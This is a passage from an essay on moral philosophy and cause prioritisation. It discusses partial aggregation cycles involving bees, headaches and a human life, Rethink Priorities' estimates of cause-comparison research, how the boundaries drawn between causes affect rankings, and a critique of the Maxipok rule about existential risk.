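- save 20,000 bees, worth 100,000
- cure 30,000 headaches, worth 150,000.

The bees outweigh the human, and the headaches outweigh the bees. But the human outweighs the headaches, because headaches don't count against a human life at all. So whichever option you choose, it seems you should have chosen another.

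The test determines only which benefits count, so someone could avoid the cycle by denying that any number of headaches outweighs 20,000 bees. This is difficult to believe, because if two headaches outweigh one bee, 40,000 headaches should outweigh 20,000 bees.

Partial aggregation faces the same problem when only humans are involved. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, considers a choice between preventing one death, 100 serious injuries or a million headaches. The injuries outweigh the death and the headaches outweigh the injuries, yet the death outweighs the headaches. This cycle needs a harm of intermediate size. With bees, a cycle arises even though the small benefits are equal in size, because a bee's life is relevant to a human life for a reason other than the size of the benefit.

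In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) defends one solution, which is to consider all the options together and ignore any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it. In the example, we should ignore the headaches because a human life is at stake, and save the bees. If saving the human becomes impossible, we should cure the headaches instead. Critics find it odd that the choice between bees and headaches should depend on a rescue we weren't going to carry out anyway.

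Voorhoeve replies with an example. You may keep a spare room empty rather than host an asylum seeker for several months, because hosting one would be generous but not obligatory. Then a friend to whom you owe a stay asks to use the room. Now you may not keep it empty, but you may still refuse your friend and give it to an asylum seeker. The friend's request changes what you may do even though you don't grant it, so it isn't absurd for an option you reject to affect the choice between the others. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with the cyclic pattern fails.

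Mann has a more specific objection. Suppose you can prevent either one death, or 1,000 serious injuries, or 999 serious injuries and a million headaches. Voorhoeve's principle favours preventing the 1,000 injuries, because the possible death makes the headaches irrelevant. But the third option is better than each of the others when we compare them in pairs. The 999 injuries alone easily outweigh the death, and the headaches more than make up for the one extra injury.

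Mann proposes comparing options in pairs and choosing one that no other option beats. If every option is beaten, we should choose the one with the most in its favour when compared with an option that beats it. Saving the human life has 50,000 in its favour against saving the bees, and saving the bees has 100,000 in its favour against curing the headaches. Curing the headaches has nothing in its favour against saving the life, so you should save the bees. The philosopher Campbell Brown would allow you to choose any option in a cycle, but Mann objects that curing the headaches seems just as wrong as it did when the only alternative was saving the life.

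Liao and Lim prefer to prevent cycles altogether, and their fixed threshold does so, but Lohmar would have to give up one of the judgements behind the combined test to accept it. If bees' lives are above the threshold and headaches are below it, we should save one bee rather than cure any number of headaches. If both are below it, no number of bees can outweigh a human life. If headaches are above it, enough headaches can outweigh a human life. Mann's rule fits Lohmar's judgements better and gives an answer when all three options are available, but the three pairwise verdicts still form a cycle.

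### Counting every benefit

The simplest way to avoid the cycle is to let all benefits add up, as Norcross and Horton do. On this view, you should cure the headaches, because doing so produces the largest total benefit.

Full aggregation directly implies that enough benefits to bees can outweigh a human life. Lohmar takes full aggregation seriously but doesn't rely on it, because the article is meant to persuade people who reject it. The article's conclusion about animals therefore doesn't depend on the headache intuition being right. The combined test is for people who accept the conclusion but want to keep that intuition.

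They face further objections, including one from the philosopher Patrick Tomlin that Liao and Lim describe. Suppose you should save ten people from severe impairment rather than one person from death, and equal numbers of mildly impaired people then join each side. Only those who join the dying person count, because they compete with severe impairments, whereas those who join the ten compete with a death. With enough additions, you should switch to saving the dying person's side, although both sides have gained the same claims.

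Horton presents a related "fatal dilemma" for partial aggregation, and Hart (2024) defends the view against it in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) also argues from risk that no partially aggregative view is adequate. An everyday case suggests why risk is awkward for such views. Most of us would drive to a pharmacy to cure a headache, despite a minute chance of dying on the way. If a billion people each took a 1 in 100 million risk of death, about ten would die, so a rule that is in everyone's interest beforehand trades a few lives for the relief of a great many headaches.

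### Very small chances

Lohmar's principle leaves out probability, so it is hard to apply to the earlier grant, which gave each future person a 1 in 100 million chance of a life. If we discount a benefit worth 50,000 by that probability, it is worth 0.0005, or one ten-thousandth of a headache. That is equally trivial as a share of a human range, so no number of these chances could outweigh one present life on the combined test.

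This application is an inference, and it depends on the discounting. If we instead consider the whole life that someone would gain if the grant succeeds, the benefit easily passes both tests. The principle doesn't determine which calculation is right, so it can't by itself answer Curran's objection.

The relative test doesn't help, because it makes small benefits relevant only when the recipient's capacity is also small, and future people will presumably have capacities like ours. Larger capacities might make a difference. For a being whose life was worth a million human lives, a 1 in 100 million chance of living would be worth 1% of a human life. Lohmar doesn't specify how large a benefit must be to count, so it is unclear whether this one would.

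Discounting would also affect the choice between salmon and people. Suppose a donation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of securing a reform that improves each fish's life by a fifth of its welfare range. The expected gain for each fish is 0.002% of that range, an even smaller share than a headache is of ours. Someone who dismisses the claims of future people because each person's expected gain is so small would have to dismiss the salmon's claims too, however many fish the reform would reach.

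## How the division of causes affects their ranking

Donors deciding whether to help farmed salmon, people in poverty or future generations usually choose a problem area first and then look for a good project. Effective altruists call these problem areas causes. Most of Lohmar's comments on comparing causes respond to *Doing Prioritization Better*, a study by the Worldview Investigations Team at Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders. The study estimates how much research compares causes. Lohmar asks what this estimate means, given that we can draw the boundaries between causes in many different places.

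### How much research compares causes

The team works with three causes: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks. It sorts research into three types. Cause prioritisation ranks whole causes. Within-cause prioritisation ranks projects inside one cause, such as bed nets and malaria vaccines. Cross-cause prioritisation ranks specific projects from different causes, such as a bed-net charity and a campaign for chickens.

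The team then used websites and short conversations with staff to estimate how much time ten organisations spend on each type. Most of the figures date from March 2025.

| Type of research | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within-cause prioritisation | 198.1 | 89.4% |
| Cause prioritisation | 19.5 | 8.8% |
| Cross-cause prioritisation | 3.95 | 1.8% |

Lohmar puts the figure for cause prioritisation at 8%. The team describes the estimates as rough, but thinks the movement may well be "radically misallocating" its research effort.

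The team credits the Global Priorities Institute with 15.8 of the 19.5 cause prioritisation staff, while noting that the institute generally didn't compare causes and worked on more basic questions. Without the institute, which closed a few months later, cause prioritisation's share falls below 2%.

### Finer and coarser causes

We can treat animal welfare as one cause, or divide it into the welfare of farmed animals and the welfare of wild animals, and then divide wild animals into vertebrates and invertebrates. Lohmar points out that the more finely we divide causes, the more research will generally count as comparing them.

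Suppose that out of 100 studies, 8 compare broad causes, such as animals and global health. Another 20 compare parts of a broad cause, such as farmed and wild animals, and the other 72 compare projects within one of those parts. If only the broad areas count as causes, 8% of the studies compare causes. If the parts count as causes, 28% of the same studies do. The share would be zero if everything were one cause, and 100% if every project were its own cause. Lohmar concludes that there may be no fundamental difference between causes and interventions (the specific things a donor can fund), though the distinction can still be useful.

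David Moss, who directs the team, replied that a finer division might not change the results much. Researchers who compare plant-based meat with corporate campaigns are still working within animal welfare, and aren't asking whether nuclear security would be a better use of the money. Moss also thinks that broad comparisons require a different style of research. Nobody can meaningfully estimate the cost-effectiveness of "animals" as a whole, so comparisons of broad causes have to rely on the causes' general features, whereas researchers can study the costs and results of a single campaign. He agreed that the distinction disappears once causes are as narrow as malaria nets in Uganda.

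Lohmar thought that Moss's first point would rule out too much. The debate about whether to help present or far-future people seems a clear case of cause prioritisation, but both causes belong under "human welfare". Almost any two causes can be placed under some wider heading.

Moss saw a real tension here, and suggested that "cause prioritisation" stands for several features that usually go together. Two of them are how broad the options are and how wide a range they come from:

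| | From one broad cause | From different broad causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad options** | Farmed or wild animals | Animals or global health |
| **Specific options** | Two salmon campaigns | A salmon campaign or bed nets |

The study's categories have no clear place for the choice between farmed and wild animals, so Lohmar and Moss can reasonably classify it differently. Moss added that a movement that only compared vertebrates with invertebrates would have more or less given up on finding the best cause. Lohmar largely agreed, saying that individuals can work on narrow comparisons, like employees with separate tasks, while the community as a whole compares everything, but that some people need to consider the full range of causes.

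Lohmar concluded that the findings were "probably rather robust", partly because little research seems to fall between very broad causes and fairly specific interventions, so a finer division would reclassify little. He offers no figures for this, but it doesn't need to be exactly right. If a tenth of the within-cause time went on choices like whether to focus on farmed or wild animals, reclassifying it would double the share for cause prioritisation to about 18%, and within-cause work would still take up 80%.

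Lohmar's other reason is that the team seems to apply its three causes loosely, as examples of how broad a cause is, so we could read the result as a claim about research at roughly that level of generality. Details of the study support this reading. The team gives Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, a little credit for cause prioritisation because its staff decide how to split a fund between AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk, although all three are global catastrophic risks.

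The team was stricter with 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. It had classified only about one of the organisation's five researchers as within-cause, but put all five in that category when 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI. If the researchers now compare different AI-related problems, a finer division of causes would move some of them back out of it. Lohmar would like to see the exercise repeated with about 15 causes.

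### Why the boundaries matter to donors

How we divide causes can also change which one ranks highest. Suppose $1,000 does 20 units of good if spent on global poverty, 30 if spent on farmed animals and 2 if spent on wild animals. A donor who treats animals as one cause, and expects to split the money evenly within it, would do 16 units of good there and so would choose poverty. A donor who treats farmed and wild animals as separate causes would choose farmed animals.

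The first donor is wrong to judge a cause by its average when they could fund only its best part. The team leaves open whether comparisons of causes describe the average project or the best ones. It suggests that comparing causes works well when causes differ a lot and the projects within each are similar. If projects vary enormously, comparing them directly is better. This offers a practical test for Lohmar's question about where to draw the lines between causes, because a useful cause would group projects that do similar amounts of good.

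Dividing causes can also lead people to undervalue projects that do good in more than one of them. Suppose a pandemic project does 6 units of good for global health and another 6 by reducing the risk of extinction. The best malaria project does 10 units for health, and the best AI project does 10 by reducing extinction risk. Specialists in health and in extinction risk would each rank the pandemic project second, though it does the most good overall.

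### Combining partial rankings

Lohmar thinks people can combine narrow comparisons to help find the best cause. Suppose one comparison ranks farmed animals above present people, and another ranks wild animals above farmed animals. Wild animals then rank above present people, because "better than" is transitive. Lohmar uses this ranking only as an illustration and doesn't endorse it.

The method works only if the partial rankings overlap. Moss had objected that animal researchers may compare farmed with wild animals while other researchers compare biosecurity with AI safety, leaving no comparison between wild animals and biosecurity. Lohmar replied that this is why each cause should appear in several partial rankings.

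Some extra comparisons are much more useful than others. Suppose wild animals rank above farmed animals, and AI safety ranks above biosecurity. Comparing wild animals with AI safety would then identify the best of the four causes, whatever the result. Learning that AI safety ranks above farmed animals would not, because wild animals might still rank above AI safety. Learning that biosecurity ranks above wild animals would put all four causes in order.

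The rankings also have to measure the same thing. Moss doubts that they usually do, because many narrow studies address only one consideration, such as whether wild animals are a bigger problem than farmed animals, or whether farmed animals are easier to help. Standards of evidence also differ between fields. Global health researchers tend to want well-tested projects, while people working on catastrophic risks will accept more speculative ones if the expected value is higher.

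Comparisons between causes are also often much less certain than comparisons within them. A commenter on the study gives the example of a chicken's moral weight, which might be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.9 of a human's. If one campaign helps 20 chickens per dollar and another gives 10 chickens an equal benefit for the same money, the first is twice as good whatever a chicken's moral weight is. But if the alternative is to give one person an equal benefit for a dollar, the first campaign is between 0.2 and 18 times as good, so we can't tell which option is better.

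Moss accepts that such comparisons are very uncertain, but replies that picking one cause and staying within it does not reduce the uncertainty. In a May announcement of a fund that spreads money across causes, Rethink Priorities (2026) makes a similar case for explicit models. With these models, donors can see, for example, how much the recommended allocation would change if they valued animal welfare twice as highly. Rethink Priorities concedes that models leave things out, but sees little reason to trust people's implicit models more.

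A further problem, which Lohmar's comments don't discuss, is that the partial rankings may form a circle if we rank causes by the strength of our moral reasons to support them. More comparisons wouldn't resolve this. Transitivity is most plausible for rankings of outcomes. It may fail for judgements about what we ought to do, as in Mogensen's train cases, and Lohmar's own combined test seems to produce a cycle.

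### Is AI one cause or several?

MacAskill has proposed on the forum that effective altruists take on many more causes, most of them related to advanced AI. Lohmar picks out seven: AI safety, AI character, the welfare of digital minds, the economic and political rights of AIs, AI-driven persuasion, AI tools for better reasoning and coordination, and the risk that people use AI to stage a coup. Research into which of these deserves the most money counts as a comparison between causes if we use MacAskill's list, but as research within a single cause if we group all seven under "AI".

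In a comment under the proposal, Lohmar says that comparing promising causes becomes especially valuable if their number grows from about 5 to 10 or 20. MacAskill seemed to put more emphasis on investing in the new causes than on finding out which are best, and Lohmar would be surprised if we couldn't still learn a lot about their expected impact. MacAskill agrees elsewhere in the discussion that some of the new causes may come to nothing and that it will take research to find out which.

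To see why Lohmar might be right, suppose one cause does 10 units of good per dollar and every other cause does 1. Choosing at random gives an average of 2.8 with five causes but only 1.45 with twenty, so there is more to gain from finding the best one. Finding it needn't take an unmanageable number of comparisons. Twenty causes make 190 pairs, but if the rankings are transitive, 19 well-chosen comparisons are enough. But if the new causes are all about equally good, the researchers would do better to start working on them than to compare them.

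### Existential risk and other ways to improve the future

Lohmar's published writings don't give an overall ranking of existential risk. The dissertation summary comes closest, but despite the expected-value case for reducing existential risk, it leaves open whether working on extreme poverty would be morally better.

It isn't obvious that existential risk should have a single rank. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population, spending on AI risk ranks above bed nets, but pandemic preparation and asteroid detection do not. Averaging the three would put existential risk as a whole well above bed nets, entirely because of AI.

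A different division separates existential risk from other ways to improve the long-term future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, criticises a rule of thumb that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "Maxipok". The rule tells people who want to do good impartially to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The paper objects that we might also affect how good the future is if we avoid catastrophe, and it divides the expected value of an action into two parts:

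(*P* − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*(*K* − *K*₀)

Here *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we take the action, and *K* is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. *P*₀ and *K*₀ are the same quantities if we do nothing useful. The first term of the sum is the value of changing the risk, and the second is the value of changing how the future goes if we survive.

In the paper's main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian controls would make civilisation 5% worse for ever. If the future is otherwise worth 100, removing the risk is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the controls are worth 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Creating the world government is therefore worse by 4 than not creating it, but it is the right choice according to Maxipok.

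Bostrom's rule would be safer if nearly all possible futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, because there would then be little to gain from improving a future in which we survive. One argument for this view is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually reach a near-best future. Rich people can satisfy their selfish wants fairly cheaply, so if future people are rich enough, even those who care only slightly about morality may spend most of their wealth on doing good.

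The paper replies that some selfish wants have no natural limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible. Two people who each want to be the richest person alive could also compete forever. Even people who spend their wealth on moral goals may be wrong about what is good, and fill the galaxy with temples to their god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear that it would change what they want.

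Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good the future can be. The paper describes a future with a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, and grants that common sense wouldn't risk near-certain extinction for a tiny chance of something even better. If such a future is already close to the limit, most futures in which we survive may be nearly as good as possible. The paper rejects this argument too. It also says that groups with different values may divide up future resources, which could leave the future anywhere between worthless and ideal.

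None of this helps if only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. The paper argues that some other effects could last too, because this century may settle which institutions govern the world, what rights digital beings have and who owns resources in space. This is the most speculative step in the argument, and the 5% loss in the world government example is an assumption.

Even if the paper is right, its line between existential risks and other risks is no sharper than the line between farmed and wild animals. If an existential catastrophe must destroy most of the future's value, a permanent tyranny that destroys 60% of it qualifies and one that destroys 40% does not. Reducing the chance of the milder tyranny would be worth two-thirds as much as an equal reduction in the chance of the worse one, but an organisation whose cause is existential risk would have no reason to consider it.
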